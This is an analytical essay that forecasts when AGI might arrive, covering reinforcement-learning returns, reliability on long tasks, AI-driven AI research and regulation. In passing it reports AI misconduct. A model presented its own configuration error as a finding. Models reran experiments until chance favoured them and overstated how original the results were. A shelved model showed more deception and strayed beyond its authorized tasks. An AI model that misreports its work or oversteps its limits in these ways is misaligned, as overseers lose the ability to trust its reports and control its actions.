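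Suppose also that rates of 10%, 20% and 30% a year are equally likely. If AGI needs one idea, the expected delay is 2.7 years. If there is a 50% chance that it needs none, the expected delay falls to 1.3 years, which would put an AGI-level system in late 2032 on average. There is an 82% chance that a missing idea causes no delay, and an 8% chance that it alone pushes AGI to 2037 or later. These figures assume that AI does not help find the idea.

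If AGI needs two ideas in sequence, the expected delay at the same rates is 7.4 years, and the chance of arrival in 2037 or later is 40%.

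## Limits of reinforcement learning, reliability and training speed

Even if AGI needs no new ideas, companies' current methods could start to yield smaller gains. Reinforcement learning produced much of the progress since 2024, but part of its growth cannot be repeated.

### The one-time gain from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning began as a small addition to pretraining, so expanding it took little extra compute. If it uses 1% of a company's training compute, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once it uses half, the same increase requires 5.5 times as much total compute.

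Suppose a company increases reinforcement learning from 1% to 50% of its training compute in two years, while the total grows 4x a year. Its compute for reinforcement learning grows 800-fold, or about 28x a year. After that, it can't grow much faster than the total. Its annual growth, measured in orders of magnitude, falls by almost 60%, although the company still spends more every year.

OpenAI trained o3 with ten times the compute of o1, released about four months earlier. *How far can reasoning models scale?* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2025) calculates that at this pace, the compute used for reinforcement learning would catch up with that of the largest training runs within about a year, and suggests that progress in reasoning models might then slow.

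Early estimates of the returns were not encouraging. Toby Ord compared OpenAI's own charts for o1 in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). Letting the model think for longer on a mathematics contest took about 100 times the compute to produce a certain gain, and reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times the compute to produce the same one. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found that success on a fixed set of problems follows an S-shaped curve:

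R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the success rate, which starts at R₀ and can't rise above A. C is the compute used, M is the compute that produces half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, using ten times M gives 91% of the possible gain and using 100 times M gives 99%, so the last tenfold increase adds little unless the company has harder problems to train on.

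Progress in 2025 also fell short of high expectations for reinforcement learning. Greenblatt had thought that a large expansion of reinforcement learning might produce a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August of that year, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. The early 2026 post *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing 10x a year and forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute.

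That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. The latest estimate from Kinniment and colleagues is a doubling every 3.6 months, which is still 10x a year. METR also saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving its successors). But pretraining began improving much faster in early 2026, which could have hidden weaker returns from reinforcement learning. The companies don't publish how they divide their compute, so outsiders can't tell whether the one-time gain is over.

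A slowdown would most affect forecasts that extend the recent trend. If time horizons went back to doubling every seven months, an automated coder would arrive more than two years later, assuming it needs a one-year horizon at 80% reliability. The reference case would be less affected because its estimate of software progress, 3x a year, comes from a study that predates reasoning models.

### Error rates on long tasks

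A long task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. The simplest model, which Ord proposed in 2025, assumes that the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every hour of the task, with hours measured by how long a person would take. The chance of finishing a task of t hours is then

P = e^(−ht)

where h is the failure rate per hour. With a 50% horizon of 27 hours, h is 2.6% an hour, or one fatal mistake every 39 hours on average. The 80% horizon is 27 × ln(1/0.8)/ln 2, or 8.7 hours. The 99% horizon is just under 24 minutes.

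Long projects therefore require very low error rates. To finish a year's work (2,000 hours) 80% of the time, an agent could make only one fatal mistake every 9,000 hours on average, about 1/230 of today's rate. It can still finish after other mistakes if it notices and fixes them.

Measured 80% horizons are shorter than this model predicts. The table uses the METR figures that tdo collected.

| Model | Measured 50% horizon | 80% horizon if failures are constant | Measured 80% horizon |
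| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |

The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. METR normally runs each task six times. If every hour of work carried the same risk of failure, only 3% to 7% of tasks would have six identical results.

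Most of GPT-5's failures on these tasks therefore came from lacking a skill the task required, rather than from random slips, so running it again would rarely have helped. This makes reliability less of a separate obstacle than the simple model implies, because an AI system that gains the missing skill succeeds on all the tasks that need it.

METR has also found that 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, so reaching the same horizon at a higher success rate takes a fixed number of extra doublings. Going from 50% to 80% takes about two and a half doublings, or nine months at the current pace. For going from 50% to 99%, the constant-failure model gives six doublings. Extending the curve that fits GPT-5's two measured horizons gives eight, which would take about two years. Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. To do so, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a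 few broken tasks could spoil the result.

People fail long tasks too, so a 99% success rate is too strict a test of whether models match them. When ErnestScribbler took failed human attempts into account, models' time horizons rose by 28% to 47%. Companies also manage unreliable workers through tests, reviews and second opinions. These methods work best where checking a job takes much less work than doing it, as is often the case in programming.

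### How long training has to take

Adding chips can shorten a training run only up to a point. The chips process a batch of text, adjust the model's parameters, then start the next batch with the adjusted model. They can share the work on each batch, but signals still need a minimum time to pass through the model's layers and back. Epoch AI calls the resulting limit on the size of a training run the latency wall.

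Larger batches help at first because the model needs fewer of them. Above a critical size, adding text to a batch does little to improve each adjustment to the model, so a bigger training run has to process more batches one after another.

As an illustration of the limit on training speed, a run the size of Grok 4's would ideally use 41 trillion tokens. If each batch holds 60 million tokens and takes at least one second, the run has about 680,000 steps and lasts at least eight days. A run with 10,000 times the compute would use 100 times as much text. With the same batch size, it would last at least 2.2 years, and probably longer because a larger model has more layers. Finishing in nine months would require batches about three times as large or much faster connections between chips.

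That run would use 5 × 10^30 FLOP, near the low end of Epoch AI's range for the wall, which starts at 3 × 10^30. In the reference case, AGI arrives in mid-2031, when the largest run has reached only about 10^30 FLOP. The largest run would not reach the bottom of the range until spring 2032, and a shortage of chips or power would delay that further. The wall matters only if AGI needs far more compute than the reference case assumes.

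Reinforcement learning on long tasks could become too slow well before then. According to METR, agents typically work several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. Suppose they are five times as fast and a model needs 1,000 rounds of practice, each starting from what it learned in the previous round. The rounds would take 67 days with tasks that take a person a day, 11 months with week-long tasks and 46 years with year-long tasks.

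Developers can run thousands of attempts in parallel, but that shortens training only if the model then needs fewer rounds of attempts. They can also score parts of an attempt before it ends, or update the model while older attempts are still running. But no company will train a model from scratch on year-long projects. Developers have to hope that skills learned on shorter tasks carry over to longer ones.

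Faster agents don't help when results take a long time to appear, as they often do in science and management but rarely do in software engineering.

### Work that a computer can't check

Since reinforcement learning needs a score, models might keep improving at checkable tasks for years while other work lags behind. Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's jobs, which include both kinds of work. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked models to do things like plan research projects and design graphics, then graded the results as they would an employee's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it.

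The failures were often due to poor judgment. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. The models did well on better-defined work. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

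Newer models still fell short in November, when none of the six tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

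The models also rated their own output above better human work. That is a bad sign for training, because companies would like to use models to judge tasks that can't be scored automatically. However, 82% is a big improvement on the best score from three weeks earlier. If progress continued at a similar rate, the gap on these tasks would close within a year, though the remaining requirements are probably the hardest.

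OpenAI's figures on its own agents show a similar gap on larger pieces of real work. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), its agents were completing 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours by November. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models.

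A 46% success rate suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The difference is larger at 80%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models with OpenAI's internal results and finds the estimate 133 times too high, which would make OpenAI's real 80% horizon about 12 minutes.

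The factor of 133 exaggerates the problem. Naam's 26.7 hours comes from extrapolating an index of benchmark scores, and METR's later measurement reached 27 hours only at 50% reliability. At 80% reliability, the horizon is about five hours, which reduces the ratio to 25. Employees also give agents some tasks that are impossible or too vague. If these made up a fifth of the total, even a perfect agent would succeed on at most about 80%. But a 25-fold gap is still large, and METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

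AGI dates depend most on whether the gap is constant or growing. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed greatly in length. If real work follows the same trend, a 25-fold gap is a 17-month lag at the current pace. Naam argues, however, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmarks implied.

Growing from 12 minutes to a working year would take a little over 13 doublings. Doubling every 3.6 months would reach a working year at the end of 2030, every seven months in autumn 2034, and every ten months at the start of 2038. The 2038 date is one of the few in the late 2030s calculated from 2026 data. However, it is weak evidence for such a slow trend because it rests on a few months of results from one company, whose staff probably gave the agents harder tasks as the models improved.

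In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also describe a "growing chasm" between checkable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They also argue that the slow pace at which people and organizations adapt will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. Slow adaptation would delay AI's effects on the economy, but it would delay AGI itself only where companies have to put AI to work before they can collect the data to improve it.

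METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model in November, to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

### The delay in the reference case

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that horizons lengthen by 0.45% for each 1% increase in effective compute. At the reference case's rate of progress, horizons would then double every 7.4 months. The table shows these gaps converted into years of delay at that rate.

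| Limit | Range | Best guess | Would it delay an automated coder? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker returns from reinforcement learning | 0–0.9 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Reliability | 0–1.5 | 0.5 | Yes, though tests catch many errors |
| Latency wall | 0 | 0 | No |
| Slow feedback on long tasks | 0–2 | 0.5 | Hardly |
| Open-ended work | 0–2.9 | 1.5 | Partly |

The 0.9-year estimate is based on software progress falling from 3x to 2x a year at the start of 2027. The 1.5-year estimate is the delay if AGI needs 80% reliability and the reference case allows only for 50%. A 99% standard would mean a delay of four to five years, but skilled people don't meet it on long tasks either. The two years for slow feedback would allow four rounds of practice, each taking six months to produce results, after everything else was ready. For open-ended work, the 25-fold gap at OpenAI corresponds to a delay of 2.9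 years. The best guess is half that because forecasters who expected AGI around 2031 had presumably allowed for some of it.

A fair guess is that all these limits together would delay an AGI-level system by about two years, to mid-2033. Adding the highest estimate for each limit gives a delay of 7.3 years, to late 2038, but that counts many of the same failures several times, since an agent with poor judgment is also unreliable and does badly on work with slow feedback.

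These limits would probably delay an automated coder by less than a year. Most of its work is checkable, but OpenAI's 75% failure rate on complex coding shows that the gap between tests and real work would still affect it somewhat.

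## How AI doing AI research changes the delays

AI is best at work that a computer can check, and much AI research is of that kind. Better AI makes researchers more productive, so they improve training methods faster, which makes the next AI better still. Whitfill's forecasts leave out this feedback loop, which would shorten most of the delays estimated so far because a company short of chips could make up more of the loss with better software.

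### When the loop accelerates by itself

Each improvement in software helps researchers find the next one, but it also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are harder to find. The law of motion for software covers both effects. If R is research effort, A is software efficiency and b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, then

growth of A ∝ R / A^b

Suppose that AI does all of a company's research on a fixed number of chips. Research effort then rises only when software improves. If R is proportional to A^p,

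growth of A ∝ A^(p − b)

If p is larger than b, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, so progress accelerates without extra compute. If p is smaller, each improvement takes longer than the last, and the burst of progress fades.

The values of b in the two forecasting models discussed earlier give an idea of what this requires. With b at 1.7, a doubling of software efficiency has to raise research effort 3.2-fold (2^1.7). The doubling lets the company run roughly twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But if labor has a weight of 0.6 in research and compute 0.4, twice as many researchers raise research effort only 1.5-fold. Better research judgment has to supply the rest by making each experiment about 2.1 times as useful. With METR's values (b at 0.65 and a weight of 0.7 on compute), each experiment has to become only 1.3 times as useful. This simple arithmetic assumes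 that the two weights add up to one. Nobody has measured how much a doubling of software efficiency improves an AI's research judgment, so both outcomes remain possible.

### Waiting for chips

The usual objection to fast acceleration is that AI systems doing research would soon run out of work, because they need chips for experiments as well as to run themselves. If a company suddenly had ten times as much research labor but no more compute, progress would become 4.6 times as fast if labor has a weight of two-thirds, as in Whitfill's appendix, but only twice as fast if the weight is 0.3.

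Those formulas assume that extra labor always helps at least a little. In the extreme case, where labor can't replace experiments at all, it would stop helping once the chips were fully used. Amdahl's law describes a similar effect in engineering, where speeding up one part of a process helps only until the slower parts limit the whole. This is already happening at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

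Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* included such bottlenecks and still found large effects. Davidson estimated that automating 20% of the tasks in AI research would speed it up about 1.3-fold, and automating 40% about 1.8-fold. Most of this gain comes from people moving to the tasks that remain. When 40% of the work is automated, for example, people can move to the other 60% and finish it 1.67 times as fast. In Davidson's simulations, automation cut the time between AI that could do 20% of all cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them by a factor of about 2.5. Davidson gave even odds that this period would last less than three years, and a 20% chance that it would last more than ten.

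The AI Futures Project divides research into coding and "research taste", its term for skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Automating coding lets a company prepare experiments faster, but it soon has more than its chips can run. Better taste avoids this limit by getting more out of each experiment. In the project's model, acceleration without extra compute therefore depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The simulations in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* range from superintelligence within months of automating research to acceleration that fades until more chips arrive. Lifland gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within three years.

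Lifland also replies to the objection about chips, arguing that a company with a vast supply of AI labor could switch to research that needs more thought and fewer experiments. That seems right in principle, but companies have had little reason to try it, so there is little evidence about how well it would work.

### One delay with and without the loop

A simple way to add the loop to the reference case is to assume that the rate of software progress triples after the first four of the six orders of magnitude. Software would then contribute 1.43 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.48, or 27x a year instead of 3x. The loop would start in September 2029, and an AGI-level system would arrive in September 2030 instead of mid-2031.

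If compute growth halves at the end of 2028 and software progress slows in proportion, the delay is 1.7 years with the loop and 2.6 years without it. The slowdown doubles the time remaining, so the delay equals the time that was left at the end of 2028, which is shorter with the loop.

A stall delays AGI more if it comes before the loop starts. A two-year freeze in compute growth that ends before the loop starts delays both the loop and AGI by 1.1 years. If the freeze begins just after the loop does, software is already providing 70% of all progress. Software alone then covers the last two orders of magnitude in 1.4 years instead of one year, so the delay is only 0.4 years.

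This advantage disappears if software can't improve without growth in compute. A two-year freeze in compute would then delay AGI by two years, whenever it happened. Using AI to do AI research could even make that research more dependent on chips, since a company that loses chips can run fewer automated researchers as well as fewer experiments.

### How much AI speeds up researchers

Studies of how much AI speeds up programmers have produced very different results. In early 2025, METR had open-source developers do some tasks with AI and others without it, chosen at random. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Some of them had little practice with the tools, which have improved a lot since.

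A follow-up trial, covered in METR's February 2026 progress report, found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. The result is probably too low, because many developers who expected AI to help a lot refused to take part in a study that would make them work without it. METR can no longer run a clean trial of this kind for the same reason.

Surveys probably err in the other direction, overstating the speedup. In March 2026, Anthropic's employees gave a median estimate that AI had raised their output fourfold. An earlier survey of 16 employees had a median of twofold, with answers from 1.3-fold to eightfold. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) found that such a survey provided little evidence, because of the small sample, the framing of the questions and people's poor judgment of their own speed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees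 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, a fourfold speedup would mean AI was as valuable as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking and meetings, which the post considers very unlikely.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to avoid self-reports by starting from the amount of code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives a speedup of

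8^0.5 = 2.8

The overall speedup is between 2.7 and 3.1 whether extra code is a poor or a good substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would spend less time coding, so AI must have made them extremely fast at it to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they would spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller gain in coding speed would be enough. The eightfold increase also rules out a strict bottleneck in the rest of the job, because with one, researchers could at most have doubled their useful code.

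But a lot of that code may not be useful. In METR's first trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they used AI. Correcting for this lowers Kwa's estimate to about 2. People also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as elaborate charts of a project's tasks. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

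Research also needs compute, so progress speeds up less than the researchers do. With Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 on labor, a 2.5-fold speedup of researchers makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the reference case, where compute accounts for more than half of all progress, total progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast.

### How much of the research AI leads

METR's estimate for Anthropic is higher. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers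 gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speedup.

That guess is the weakest part of the estimate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup. But better data or a new training method could explain some of it, and METR thinks that other causes did matter in late 2025. If AI alone made total progress 1.8 times as fast, software progress in the reference case would have to be 2.8 times as fast. With Greenblatt's weights, that would take a more than sixfold speedup of researchers, far above Kwa's estimate. Anthropic's staff were writing more code by October than in the period Kwa studied, so the true speedup has probably risen, but sixfold is still hard to believe.

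Anthropic was more cautious, reporting publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found figures in the private version of the same report that implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low.

The company also estimates that Claude led, rather than just helped with, 26% of its research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three measures that would let the public follow the pace of AI development. People supervised the work, but Anthropic's own models rated how much of it Claude had led, so the share is too high if they overrate their own work. Claude may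 also have contributed a smaller share of the progress, since employees probably hand over the easiest projects first. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads most of the research by mid-2027 and nearly all of it by the end of that year. Few trends that start near zero keep their early pace, so those dates are probably too early.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in October, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The index is self-reported, and a steady trend could result from a speedup offsetting slower gains elsewhere. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in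 building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October report deserves more weight because Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement and, as an executive promoting new models, has a reason to sound optimistic. The forecasting company FutureSearch gives only about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing one of its thresholds for automated research by the end of 2027.

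### Tests of independent research

Outsiders can test directly whether AI can do research without people. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye of Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a recent method from human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI model had seen this method. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% ignoring how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

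Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups made the results look more original than they were. A company would have to check all such work by hand, which would use up much of the time saved by using the models. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training still didn't match it, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

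The comparison is biased against the models because Epoch AI chose a human method that had already succeeded, while most human attempts to invent a new technique also fail. A team of people with the same 3,000 hours might also have found nothing. The comparison also covered only one task, and neither model is among the best available now.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) used a different test with a similar result. Agents had six days to answer the main question of each of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors judged their answers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both answers.

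AI does much better when success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, in small models, with standard tests to score each attempt. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. Starting from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the agents' results. But the researchers had at most eight hours each, while the agents could try one method after another.

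### Whether the loop has started

The evidence suggests that AI has made engineering much faster while people still supply the judgment. It fits less well with the view that the loop is already running and will soon accelerate. Agents succeed at research with a clear score but fail when they have to decide what is worth trying, and that ability matters most once experiments have to wait for chips. METR's estimate is good evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up, but a single doubling doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, the pace could double once and then level off or fall back.

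The skeptical evidence, however, is quickly becoming outdated. Epoch AI's two models date from before September. METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, which counts against the strongest form of the objection about chips. IFP, a Washington think tank, concludes that there is good evidence of rapid progress toward automated research, but that its effect on the pace of AI is much less understood.

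The most useful measurement would be of software progress alone. Every few months, a company could use its latest methods to train a small model to the same level of ability and publish how much compute that took. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three a year, the loop would have had little effect. A 27-fold fall each year would match the tripling in the worked case. If the rate of decline kept rising while research compute stayed constant, that would show the loop was accelerating by itself.

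Epoch AI could also repeat its test on 20 or 30 inventions and give human teams the same chips and time. Its staff have rated how far AI automates each of over sixty AI research tasks, from 0 to 5, and Epoch AI suggests tracking these ratings over time. High scores for choosing experiments would matter more than further gains in coding. Companies could settle much of the argument about chips by reporting how long finished experiment plans wait for computing power. If the wait kept growing while progress stayed flat, extra AI researchers would no longer be adding much.

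### The delay in the reference case

The table gives delays in years, calculated with simple arithmetic, for obstacles from earlier sections. For each obstacle, the first figure assumes that software keeps its own pace, and the second assumes that it slows in proportion to compute. For the shortage of training data, the second figure instead assumes that software loses half its value. The third column uses the worked case, in which the loop starts in September 2029. In the last column, software progress triples at the end of 2026, which is close to taking METR's estimate at face value.

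| Obstacle | No loop | Loop from September 2029 | Loop from the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute growth halves at the end of 2028 | 1.0–2.6 | 0.4–1.7 | 0.1–0.4 |
| Chip supply slows gradually from 2028 | 1.3–4.2 | 0.5–2.5 | 0.1–0.5 |
| Taiwanese chip production stops at the start of 2027 | 2.5–4.5 | 2.5–4.5 | 1.0–4.5 |
| Power grows only 20% a year from 2028 | 1.9–6.0 | 1.1–4.5 | 0.3–2.4 |
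| Training data runs short from 2028 | 1.4–3.6 | 0.8–2.7 | 0.2–1.4 |
| Arrival of AGI without any obstacle | mid-2031 | September 2030 | June 2029 |

The loss of Taiwan's chip plants causes the same delay in the first two cases because it comes early enough to hold up the loop itself. Obstacles that begin in 2028 or later lose much of their effect. The severe power shortage could delay AGI until mid-2037 without the loop, but the latest date is early 2035 if the loop starts in 2029.

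The loop would also shorten the wait for a missing idea, if AI helps to find new ideas as much as it helps with ordinary software. At the discovery rates used earlier, the expected delay from one missing idea would fall from 2.7 years to 0.8 years if the loop starts in 2029. But AI has so far been worst at finding new ideas. If the missing idea is the one AI needs for good research judgment, people will have to find it mostly by themselves, and the loop will start late.

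AI that contributes to AI research could bring the full automation of that research much closer. But it would hardly shorten delays from slow feedback, so AI could still lag in fields such as management and medicine, where feedback is slow.

A fair guess lies between the last two columns. AI doing AI research would then make an AGI-level system arrive about a year and a half earlier, around the start of 2030, and would roughly halve the delay from a shortage of chips, power or data that starts in 2028 or later.

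## Regulation, pauses and voluntary restraint

Governments could cause the longest delay, because better software can make up for missing chips but not for a law that forbids a company from training its next model. However, the laws they have passed so far will probably delay AGI by weeks at most.

How long a regulation, pause or voluntary commitment delays AGI depends mainly on what it restricts. Limits on releases keep a finished model from customers while its developer builds the next one, whereas limits on training or research also slow the next one. Either kind of limit delays AGI less if rival companies or other countries continue development.

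### Reports and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

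The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) expected 103 to 306 models to pass that threshold by the end of 2028. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes that American states and other governments increasingly agree on published safety plans, despite their political differences.

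None of these laws requires a company to get permission before training a model. Staff can write the reports during training, so the delay should be a few weeks at most. The first year of SB 53 supports this, since AI progress sped up during 2026. The penalties are also small. The RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter.

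The White House has preferred voluntary promises. On September 29, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Auditors with no power to stop anything won't delay AGI, but hiring them is a start toward stricter rules, which would need people inside the companies to check compliance.

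### Approval before release

Three bills in Congress would let the federal government block a dangerous model, though none had become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act would set up testing but no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the three, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before internal use and before release.

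Delays from reviews before release don't add up, because a company can train its next model while the government tests the last one. If every review takes three months, the public would get AGI three months late, but the company would have built it on the original date. Reviews before internal use can add a delay with each model, because they also keep researchers from using it to build its successor.

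The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a review requirement is only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. An understaffed agency might approve everything, or it might create a queue. If five companies each submitted a model every two months and the agency could test 20 a year, ten models would be waiting after the first year, and a new one would wait six months.

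In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited roughly a month longer for a new model. The decision probably delayed OpenAI's research by less than that.

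### Limits on the pace of research

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, or how many resources go into them. CAISI could require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. But the sponsors published an outline of the bill only in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, those measures would start around the beginning of 2029, a year after the AI Futures Project's latest date for AGI. Only the power to issue emergency halting orders would start almost immediately.

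California could act sooner. SB 27, which a state senator introduced on December 7, would take effect on April 1, 2027. It would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for AI research and make them wait for a set period before using a new model to do that research. The bill leaves the cap and the length of the waiting period blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and think it might gain "quite optimistically, a year or so".

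A waiting period matters only once AI does much of the research. In the worked case where AI triples the rate of software progress from September 2029, a nine-month wait would delay that speedup by nine months and AGI by about four. Anthropic already has a 14-day waiting period, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. By the same arithmetic, a wait of that length would delay AGI by less than a week.

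A cap on research compute would have an immediate effect. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research with published results. That leaves 5% for making AI more capable, though the proposal assumes that the safety research would add about as much to capabilities as that 5%.

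If a company had been using half its compute to improve its models, the cap would cut that compute fivefold. In the reference case, this would delay AGI by 0.6 years if software progress kept its pace and by 1.2 years if it slowed in proportion. The delay is short because the cap is a percentage of total compute, which grows 4x a year, so research compute would return to its old level after 14 months.

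### How software erodes a cap

A fixed limit on training compute also becomes less effective as software improves. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, estimated that better chips and algorithms together cut the cost of training a model of a given ability about 1,000-fold in five years.

SB 27 has this weakness because both of its limits exempt models that took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Grok 4 took about 50 times that much. If software progress is 3x a year, a developer could match Grok 4 below the threshold after three and a half years, or after 20 months at 10x a year. Lifland and colleagues think a new model below the threshold can probably already beat the larger, older models that companies could use under a several-month wait. Companies could then do their research with small models and avoid the wait. The group recommends removing or revising the exemption.

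Even if training compute were permanently frozen at its January 2027 level, software progress of 3x a year would still produce AGI in spring 2037 in the reference case, a delay of 5.8 years. If the lack of compute for experiments also halved software progress, AGI would not arrive until 2047. The delay from a long cap therefore depends largely on how much it slows research.

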